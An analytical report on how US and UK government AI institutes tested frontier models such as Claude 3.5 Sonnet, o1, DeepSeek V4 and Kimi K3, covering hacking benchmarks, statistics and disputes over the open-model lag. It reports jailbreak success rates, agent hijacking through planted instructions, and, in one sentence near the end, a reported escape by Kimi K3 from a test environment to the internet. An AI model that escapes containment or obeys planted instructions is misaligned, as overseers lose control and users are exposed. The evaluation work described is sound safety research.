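An institute that uses Inspect doesn't need a developer's test software, but it still needs access to the model. For the hacking and general ability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, the US centre used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that aren't available to the public and have some safeguards switched off. These versions still had the refusals that the companies had trained into them, so the scores may understate the American models' abilities.

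## The joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The earliest detailed public accounts of governments testing American frontier models are two reports from late 2024. On 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI published their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four weeks earlier. On 18 December, they published their tests of OpenAI's o1, a model released on 5 December that works through a problem at length before it answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

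The US centre had signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of August, so it had less than two months to prepare to test Claude. Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release, early enough for the companies to act on them. The public read the findings only after the models were on sale.

The institutes chose the tests and wrote the reports. They published many results task by task, so outsiders can redo some of the calculations, which is rarely possible with later government tests of American models.

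### How the institutes ran the tests

The two governments ran separate tests and helped each other improve their methods. The US centre relied on public test sets and rebuilt those for agent tasks in the UK institute's Inspect software. The UK institute used both public and private tasks. Both also tested "reference models", older or rival models already on the market, to see whether the new model had any capabilities that weren't already publicly available.

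The institutes' staff used a practice set of tasks to fix their prompts and tools before running the full set. They did an extra round of fixes for o1 because the version OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors and ran everything again.

For hacking tasks, the institutes mainly reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. They also reported Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

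The table compares the main results with those in OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1. Figures in brackets are for the best reference model unless the table names another.

| Domain and tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | OpenAI on o1 | Label for the o1 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, US centre | 32.5% of tasks (35%) | 45% (35%) | 13% of professional-level challenges (o1-preview 16%) | Added |
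| Hacking, UK institute | 90% of the easiest tasks (82%) | 79% (90%) | 46% of high-school challenges (o1-preview 50%) | Confirmed |
| Biology, US centre | Below human experts on three of five question sets | Below experts on four of five | Below experts at correcting lab protocols | Confirmed, with additions |
| AI development, US centre | 57% of the best human improvement (48%) | 48% (49%) | Low risk from autonomy, as for o1-preview | Confirmed |
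| Software engineering, UK institute | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) | Low risk from autonomy, as for o1-preview | Confirmed |
| Safeguards, both institutes | Known attacks mostly worked | Not tested | 5–6% of attempts in an online contest worked | None |

None of these o1 results counts as "repeated", because neither institute reran the tests in OpenAI's card. The labels are harder to apply to the Claude results, because the joint report compares Claude with other models and with human experts but contains none of Anthropic's own scores. Some of these results must still be additions, since Anthropic could not have published scores on the hacking tasks and harmful requests that the UK institute had kept private. The US centre's scores on public test sets are weaker evidence of expertise, because any competent outsider could have run those tests.

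### Eighteen hacking tasks against fourteen

The US centre tested hacking with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford University researchers took from four professional competitions. The fastest human team's time, a rough guide to difficulty, ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. o1 solved 18 challenges, a Pass@10 of 45%. Claude and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, each solved 14, or 35%.

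A gap of four tasks could easily be chance. The error bars in the report show the standard error, which for pass-or-fail tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)), where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *N* is the number of tasks. For o1 this is √(0.45 × 0.55/39), or 8.0 percentage points, and for Claude it is 7.6. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the 10-point gap between them would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. Statisticians usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. By this calculation, a 10-point gap would need a test of about 190 tasks.

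But the models attempted the same tasks, so it is fairer to compare them task by task. o1 solved all 14 challenges that Claude solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four would have been as likely to be solved by Claude alone as by o1 alone, and the same model would have solved all four one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%). That probability is lower than in the first calculation but still above the usual 5% threshold.

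Only seven of the 40 tasks distinguish the models. All five models solved 11 tasks, and none solved any of another 22, including every task that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

Three of the seven were cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. It solved one of them in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so in a rerun o1 could well have failed this task or Claude could have solved it. o1 solved another in three of ten attempts. It solved the last, called "Permuted", every time, while the other four models failed all 40 of their attempts, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The US centre's results therefore firmly show only that o1 could solve one type of code-breaking problem that the other models couldn't.

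### A different ranking in the UK tests

The UK institute used 47 hacking tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately by its own staff and outside experts. Expert reviewers graded each task by the skill it required, from "technical non-expert" up through "apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years in the profession.

At the non-expert level, o1's Pass@10 was 79% and Claude's was 90%. The November report put 29 tasks at this level, so the percentages fit 23 and 26 solved, a difference of about three tasks. The institute considered o1's performance in line with the best reference models.

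The December report gives two apprentice-level scores for o1. The summary at the start of the hacking chapter gives 46%, the same as Claude's score, but the results section gives 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a shorter account on NIST's website, also gives 36% and 46%. The lower figure is probably right, but it doesn't match the 13 apprentice tasks counted in the results section, where solving four would be 31% and solving five 38%. It does match five tasks out of 14, the number in the November report. In any case, o1's two scores differ by one task.

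Claude's own scores also rose between the two reports, although it was nominally the same model. Its apprentice-level score went from 36% to 46% and its Cybench score from 13 tasks to 14. The American results suggest that o1 was better at hacking and the British results that Claude was, but the scores are too noisy to support either conclusion with confidence.

OpenAI tested o1 on more than 100 challenges it chose itself, with 12 attempts at each. o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. o1-preview scored 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview following instructions better, and rated o1's hacking risk as low. The UK institute confirmed this with different tasks, finding that o1 was no better than existing models.

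On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks and o1-preview solved 14. This US result comes closest to contradicting OpenAI, but the gap might be due to chance, so it can't refute OpenAI's findings. The US centre's 45% solve rate also doesn't show better elicitation than OpenAI's 13%, because OpenAI left out challenges that could be solved by copying a textbook example, while Cybench includes some that a human team solved within minutes.

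### Biology

The US centre used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory work such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in a procedure. It let the models use Python programs for analysing sequences because the human experts in the comparison also had tools. With these programs, Claude did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, and o1 came close to matching them. On 33 questions about molecular cloning, o1 matched the experts when the centre scored the model's most frequent answer from 20 trials.

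These results on sequences and cloning add to those in OpenAI's card. They also show some skill in elicitation, because earlier biology tests had often given models no tools. The US centre described its tools as fairly basic and thought better ones could raise the scores further.

On laboratory protocols, OpenAI and the US centre started from the same 108 questions. The centre kept them as multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI turned them into open questions and recruited 19 scientists with doctorates for comparison. Both found that o1 did worse than experts, so the results support each other, though OpenAI's test was harder. The centre also rewrote 200 of its sequence questions as open questions and found that scores generally fell, a sign that multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's ability.

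OpenAI's published tests dealt much more directly with biological weapons than the US centre's did. OpenAI asked experts to compare answers about creating biological threats from a version of o1 without safety training with answers from other experts, and they judged the model's answers more accurate 75% of the time. OpenAI rated the chemical and biological risk as medium because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The US centre's questions dealt with ordinary research, and it remained uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real-world risks.

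The UK institute also tested both models in biology but wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It may have learned more than OpenAI did, but OpenAI is clearly ahead in the public record. Governments have an advantage in related areas. OpenAI wrote that it had used no classified information in its nuclear tests, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the help of the US Department of Energy. The joint reports include no nuclear tests. Other agencies, including the National Security Agency, helped the US centre with o1. The NSA's hacking experts read the logs, but the report doesn't include their opinions of the model.

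### Software and AI development

The US centre measured how well a model could improve other machine learning systems, on a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% matches the best human result. o1 averaged 48% and the best reference model 49%. The report calls these averages over nine tasks, but its table lists only eight, and the averages match those eight. Counting only the best of ten attempts at each task raised o1's score to 81% and put it first, ahead of o1-preview at 78%.

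In the UK institute's tests, Claude solved 67% of software engineering tasks and o1 solved 50%. The best two models on general reasoning were almost level, with o1-preview at 58% and o1 at 57%. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, o1 scored 44% on the middle difficulty level and Claude scored 29%.

o1 succeeded in only 24% of attempts at "Bugged Tools", a test that OpenAI wrote and published in which some of the tools a model must use are faulty. o1-preview succeeded in 73% and Claude in 72%. The UK institute ran 1,000 versions of the task ten times each, so the standard errors are only about two points, and the gap is about 17 times as large as chance variation would suggest. This is one of the best-supported findings in the report, but the shorter account on NIST's website doesn't mention it. The finding adds to what OpenAI's card reported,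 though tool-calling faults in the version of o1 that the institutes received may explain part of the low score.

OpenAI's card also summarises tests by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that help show how much those faults mattered. METR also found that o1 did worse than a public model when using a simple agent scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold, o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the simple one and did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because it had used the tools incorrectly.

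The UK institute repaired serious errors in its software agent but didn't otherwise adjust it to raise scores. The 50% score for o1 is therefore more likely to understate its ability than to show that it was a weaker programmer than Claude. The comparison with METR's results isn't exact, because METR tested an earlier version of o1, but it suggests that the institute's elicitation was behind that of a good private evaluator at the time.

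### Claude's safeguards

The tests of Claude's safeguards produced much clearer results than the tests of its abilities. The UK institute used an attack on the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had developed for the previous version, without changing it. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Claude complied with 78% of requests in a single attempt and 98% at least once in five attempts. In a separate test of harmful agent tasks, a simple template raised compliance from 13% to 84%.

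An attack can also make a model's answers worse, which would make its compliance less worrying. The institute checked for this with hard science questions, and Claude's accuracy barely changed, from 60.6% without the attack to 60.1% with it. Another old attack, given 20 attempts at each request, succeeded with only 19% of requests on the new model, down from 53% on the previous one.

The US centre tried four attacks and scored how helpful Claude's answers were from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. With each attack, at least half scored 4 or 5. A language model scored the answers, and the centre compared its scores with those of its own staff for 50 answers. Their scores matched exactly on 32 and differed by more than one point on only three, although staff had no written scoring guide and had used the same 50 answers to improve the automatic scorer.

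The centre used a helpful-only version of Claude as the scoring model, so by autumn 2024 at least one developer was giving an institute special access.

The institutes wrote that these results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Their general conclusion, that determined users could get past the safeguards, therefore confirmed what researchers already knew. The institutes also found that the upgrade had left known weaknesses in place, and they measured how serious those weaknesses were. US AISI and UK AISI noted in their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that a company can also prevent misuse by other means, so the results can't determine the model's overall risk.

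### The limits that the institutes described

In both reports, the institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as an indication of whether a model was safe or suitable for release.

The institutes also expected users to get more out of the models than the tests had, because their access was short and they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost. Their error bars cover the choice of tasks but don't show how scores might change with a different scaffold. The UK institute tried only one type of scaffold on o1's hacking tasks, and wrote that it couldn't assess the upper limit of the model's abilities. With Claude, it had also given hints by hand to see how much help the model needed on tasks it had failed. On one of these, Claude couldn't write a working attack even with the correct strategy and part of the code. The institute didn't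 do this kind of testing with o1, and said that more time for it would have produced more insightful results.

The institutes seem to have been short of time for checking too. Besides the two scores for o1 at the apprentice level and the missing ninth task, the November report gives the best reference model's score on the US centre's machine learning tasks as 48% in one place and 46% in another. The UK institute also admitted running some of Claude's tasks fewer times than it intended. These errors are small, and readers can find them only because the institutes published so much detail.

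### Institute findings in system cards since 2025

OpenAI's system card for o1 has one sentence about the institutes, stating that they tested a version of the model and that their evaluations are "not included in this report". It has several paragraphs on tests by METR and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, which was possibly because the institutes were about to publish their own report.

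The two governments don't appear to have published another joint report of this kind on an American model. Since 2025 the public has learned of their findings mostly from paragraphs in the developers' system cards, such as those from 2026 that list vulnerabilities the UK institute discovered. The UK institute has also published some results itself. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published posts about weaknesses the institutes found, including ways around safeguards against misuse and ways to hijack AI agents.

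In one respect, these paragraphs are better evidence of expertise than the 2024 reports. A company has little reason to credit a government with finding a flaw that its own staff had already found, so a credited flaw is almost certainly one they had not found. The 2024 benchmarks mostly measured things that OpenAI could have measured itself. A vulnerability is also more useful to a developer than a score, because the developer can fix it before release.

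The developer decides how much detail a system card includes. Without the number of attempts, the list of tasks and the failures, outsiders can't repeat a calculation like the one for Cybench or notice that two scores conflict. Developers can still be candid. OpenAI's o1 card includes METR's complaint that it had not received information about the tool formats o1 was trained to use. The card also refers readers to the full reports by METR and Apollo Research, so they can check OpenAI's summary against those reports. They can't do this when an institute's finding appears only in a system card.

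## US evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The US centre can test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's permission, so its reports on them should show any expertise of its own. In at least two of the five reports, the centre's results conflict with the developer's claims.

| Date | Model | Developer | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
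| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Best Chinese model so far, but behind older US models on practical tasks |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Level with a US model six months older |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI | Well behind the best US models at hacking |

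The report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but includes a stock market value from 17 July, so the public version probably came out later that month.

### The reports of 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model.

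CAISI's December report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released five weeks earlier. Kimi's scores were very uneven. On school mathematics competition problems, Kimi scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%. On the hacking puzzles in Cybench, Kimi scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 74%. CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on V3.1, though on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, Kimi scored 51% and V3.1 scored 37%.

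Any overall rating of a model like this depends on how much weight the tester gives each kind of test. Until 2026, the centre's reports gave only separate scores, which readers could weigh for themselves. Reports since then also combine the scores into one number, which the centre uses to estimate how many months behind a model is.

### How the centre's capability scale works

The method comes from school examinations, where it is called item response theory. The centre treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

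*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty is expected to solve it half the time. Models don't all need to take the same tests, because shared tasks make their results comparable. According to CAISI, the five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) have equal weight, as do the tests within each field.

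The centre then converts ability into points, much like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, so a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about three.

In May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 solves one time in ten. On a task that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should almost never fail, but that improves its success rate by less than five percentage points. The ratings therefore depend mainly on hard tasks, because easy ones hardly separate the two models.

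Each rating has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18. This margin doesn't account for the choice of tests. The formula gives each model a single ability score across all tests, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking gets a rating somewhere in between, and that rating changes if the centre changes the mix of tests.

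### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

The centre evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026, the month the model was released. It judged that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. But when its staff used DeepSeek's published scores, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

DeepSeek wrote in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", longer than the two months its published scores implied. It also reported that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, then five months old, in its internal tests of agent work. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found that this admission fits estimates of an American lead of roughly seven months. The centre's estimate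 of the lag is therefore about six months longer than DeepSeek's published scores imply, but only two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own estimate.

Nearly all of the disagreement over the scores comes from three of the centre's nine tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
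| Average of the other six tests | 92% | 87% | 88% |

V4 scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, but did as well on the other six tests, as DeepSeek's figures suggest. CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 were the only tests V4 took in their fields, and PortBench was one of two in software. If the centre's equal weights applied to the nine tests V4 took, these three made up half the total.

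CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges that the centre selected from a training platform at Arizona State University. In PortBench, the centre's private benchmark, a model rewrites a working command-line program in another language and is scored on the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 is a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, and the centre used the test's "semi-private" questions, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

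The centre rated V4 near GPT-5, but V4 scored higher on all four tests that appear in both the centre's December 2025 table, which includes GPT-5, and its May 2026 table, which includes V4. The scores were 74% against 63% in software repair, 90% against 87% in science, and 97% and 96% against 92% on two mathematics tests. The centre may have changed its prompts or token budgets between the reports, which would make the scores hard to compare. V4's rating seems to depend on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and neither table has GPT-5's scores on those three tests. Publishing those scores would let outsiders check the eight-month figure directly.

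### Why V4 did worse on the centre's tests

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known public tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks this is common among open-weight developers. It cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their makers work harder at raising public scores. This explanation fits the results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 but not CTF-Archive, where V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by almost as much even though the challenges come from a public platform.

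V4 may also be weaker at the skills these tests measure, but a general weakness at long tasks should have shown up on public tests of agent work too. DeepSeek's table shows V4 level with Opus 4.6 on several of those, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, where V4 scored 67.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%.

The centre's set-up may also have lowered V4's scores. Before relying on its results, the centre checked for this by using the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproducing a score that DeepSeek had published on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The centre got 90% and DeepSeek 90.1%. This is good evidence that the centre ran the model correctly, which takes some skill for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions that require no tools, so the match supports the ARC-AGI-2 result more than it supports the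 results on CTF-Archive and PortBench, where the model acts as an agent.

The only agent test that both DeepSeek and the centre ran was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and listed 80.8% for Opus 4.6. The centre's scores were 74% and 79%, about seven and two points lower. The standard error on V4's score was almost three points, so some of this may be chance. Different limits on the length of a run may explain more. DeepSeek allowed 500 steps, with up to 512,000 tokens of text in view at each. The centre allowed half a million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token read or reread counts a further 2%. A run that used all of DeepSeek's allowance could reach about five million weighted tokens from rereading alone, ten times the centre's cap. Few runs would go that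 far, but the centre's report doesn't show how many of V4's runs hit the cap.

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of the V4 report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. They traced the large gap in ratings to the same three tests, and objected that the centre had run V4 on only part of CTF-Archive and estimated the rest, that PortBench was private, and that the centre scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

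These objections are weaker than they look. The formula can estimate a model's ability from part of a test if the centre chose that part fairly, so using only part of a test mainly makes the result less precise. The centre scored every model on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way, so the comparison is fair even if the scores don't match the leaderboard. Held-out tests like PortBench usually have to be kept secret, and the centre had at least fixed its set of tests in advance.

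Brand and Lambert's objection to the agent scaffold is stronger. The centre gave every model the same simple loop with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train models to work inside particular coding programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert argue that a fair comparison would let each model use the program and prompts that suit it best. A shared loop makes the tests consistent, but it can disadvantage some models more than others. DeepSeek's own software for coding tests was also minimal, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, so the loop alone probably doesn't explain why the centre's scores were lower. The centre could check this by running Claude Code and similar programs in Inspect.

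The two writers also disagree about what better tests would show. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, believes open models are closer to closed ones than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert believes they are further behind.

### The same dispute over GLM-5.2

CAISI again used PortBench to check a developer's claim, this time about GLM-5.2. Z.ai said that its model's ability on standard coding tests was roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at coding when Z.ai released it. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.6 in May, and CAISI concluded that it was significantly less capable than Opus 4.6 on that test. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on public software repair tasks, scoring 75% against 87%, but matched it on science questions and in mathematics.

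Z.ai had published no test results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so all the centre's results in those areas were new to the public.

The centre made an effort to get GLM-5.2's best performance. It ran the model at the reduced numerical precision that Z.ai appeared to use for its own customers. The centre's scores on two tests matched those Z.ai had published, which suggested that the lower precision did no harm. On mathematics tests, it used a one-line prompt that Z.ai had published, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. The models in the centre's table were all within four points of each other on those tests, so the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. The centre's use of Z.ai's prompt suggests that independent testers still depend on developers for some of their elicitation.

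Overall, the centre rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which put its lag at six months, against eight for V4 Pro in May. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the July rating used 15 tests instead of 16 and left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests that had lowered V4's rating. On PortBench, V4 scored 44% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%, so the newer model did no better on that test.

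### What other measures of the lag show

UK AISI tested the same two models with its own hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

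The US centre and the British institute both placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. They used different tasks, so each result confirms the other. V4's lag on the British network test was more than seven months, in line with the US centre's overall figure. The British institute considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks. It also says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

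Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag. Its index uses a method similar to the US centre's to combine many tests. On this index, the best open model trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the top open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

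| Source | Model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro | Reasoning | 3–6 |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's scores | V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, January to May 2026 | Broad index | 4 |
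| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine tests in four fields | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Broad index | 3.4 |

Much of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the data, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models. If Epoch instead requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

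Lags measured in months are also rough, because the frontier advances in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag could reasonably be reported as eight months, counting from the release of GPT-5, which it had just overtaken, or as five, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which was clearly ahead of it.

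Measured by ability, Epoch's and the US centre's estimates of the gap are closer than their headline figures suggest. Epoch put the average gap between open and closed models at eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US centre found that V4 was about as good as GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best American model it tested.

The remaining difference comes mostly from the tests. Epoch warns that its figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. The centre counteracts the first problem by including unpublished tests. It also gives half the weight to V4's three weakest tests, and V4 might have done better on a broader set in those fields. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to expressing the gap as a single distance because this hides which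 abilities are behind. The centre's figures for V4 support him, since V4 had caught up with Opus 4.6 in mathematics but not in hacking or rewriting software.

Eight months is at the high end of these estimates, but it isn't an outlier, because the British network test also supports a high estimate. Two months is harder to defend because DeepSeek's own report contradicts it.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

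UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 under worse conditions than the other Chinese models. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July, so they couldn't have downloaded it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the small number of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". The institutes didn't state where the model ran. If it ran on Moonshot's machines, the company could have seen the questions.

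One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target, with any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models did so with 20 on average. With no successes in 41 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate is very probably below about 7%.

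GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same test in the US centre's report a few weeks earlier, with a standard error of about one point. The institutes don't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the budget or the scaffold. The difference is much smaller than the gap to the American models, but it is a third of Kimi's lead over GLM-5.2.

The other test was a 32-step attack on the British institute's simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network on its own. Two American models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes pointed out that real networks have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacks.

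Kimi's overall hacking score has a wider margin of error than any other model's because it is based only on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, might explain the gap.

The assessment also covered only hacking ability, and reports of other kinds of problems soon followed. In his August letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment that month and reached the open internet. He quoted the researcher who reported the escape, who thought the model would pursue a goal "by any means necessary".

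### Whether Chinese models are cheaper

The centre's conclusions about cost changed between 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, NIST listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings because one American model did similar work for 35% less on average across 13 tests. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek charged less per token, but according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the centre counted the cost of everything needed to finish a task, including retries and tool calls. This is a sensible measure because a model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it needs far more tokens.

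In May 2026 the centre found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after the centre excluded those that performed much worse than V4 on public tests or cost much more per token. The centre compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so money spent on failed attempts didn't count.

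The UK institute chose more expensive American models for comparison and found a far larger difference. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. Both results can be right, because a company that would be happy with GPT-5.4 mini saves little by switching to V4, while one that would otherwise pay for Opus 4.5 could save a great deal. The UK figures use advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

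### Hijacking and safeguards

In the centre's 2025 security tests, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

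By July 2026 the centre had a private hijacking test, HijackEval, in which an agent works through simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. None of the publicly known attacks that the centre tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. The model withstood the centre's own attacks for longer than other Chinese models, though not as long as the American ones. But it refused none of ten tasks that required building a working software attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

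In the July report, the centre ran the American models with their companies' filters switched on and the Chinese models without any added filters. This favours the American models, but it reflects how people use each kind, since someone who downloads a model gets no filter unless they add one. The centre also noted that anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals altogether. The rates for Chinese models are therefore a lower bound on possible misuse, and a good score is less reassuring for them than for a closed model.

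### Political framing and the missing censorship results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the September 2025 report as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" that made clear that "American AI dominates". The centre was more careful, writing in passages quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk that including a model in the report did not "assert [its] superiority over any other model" and that the measurements had known limitations.

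Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected to the "adversary" label and accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not. This distinction matters more for Lutnick's warning that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous" than for the test results, because planted instructions can mislead a DeepSeek agent wherever it runs.

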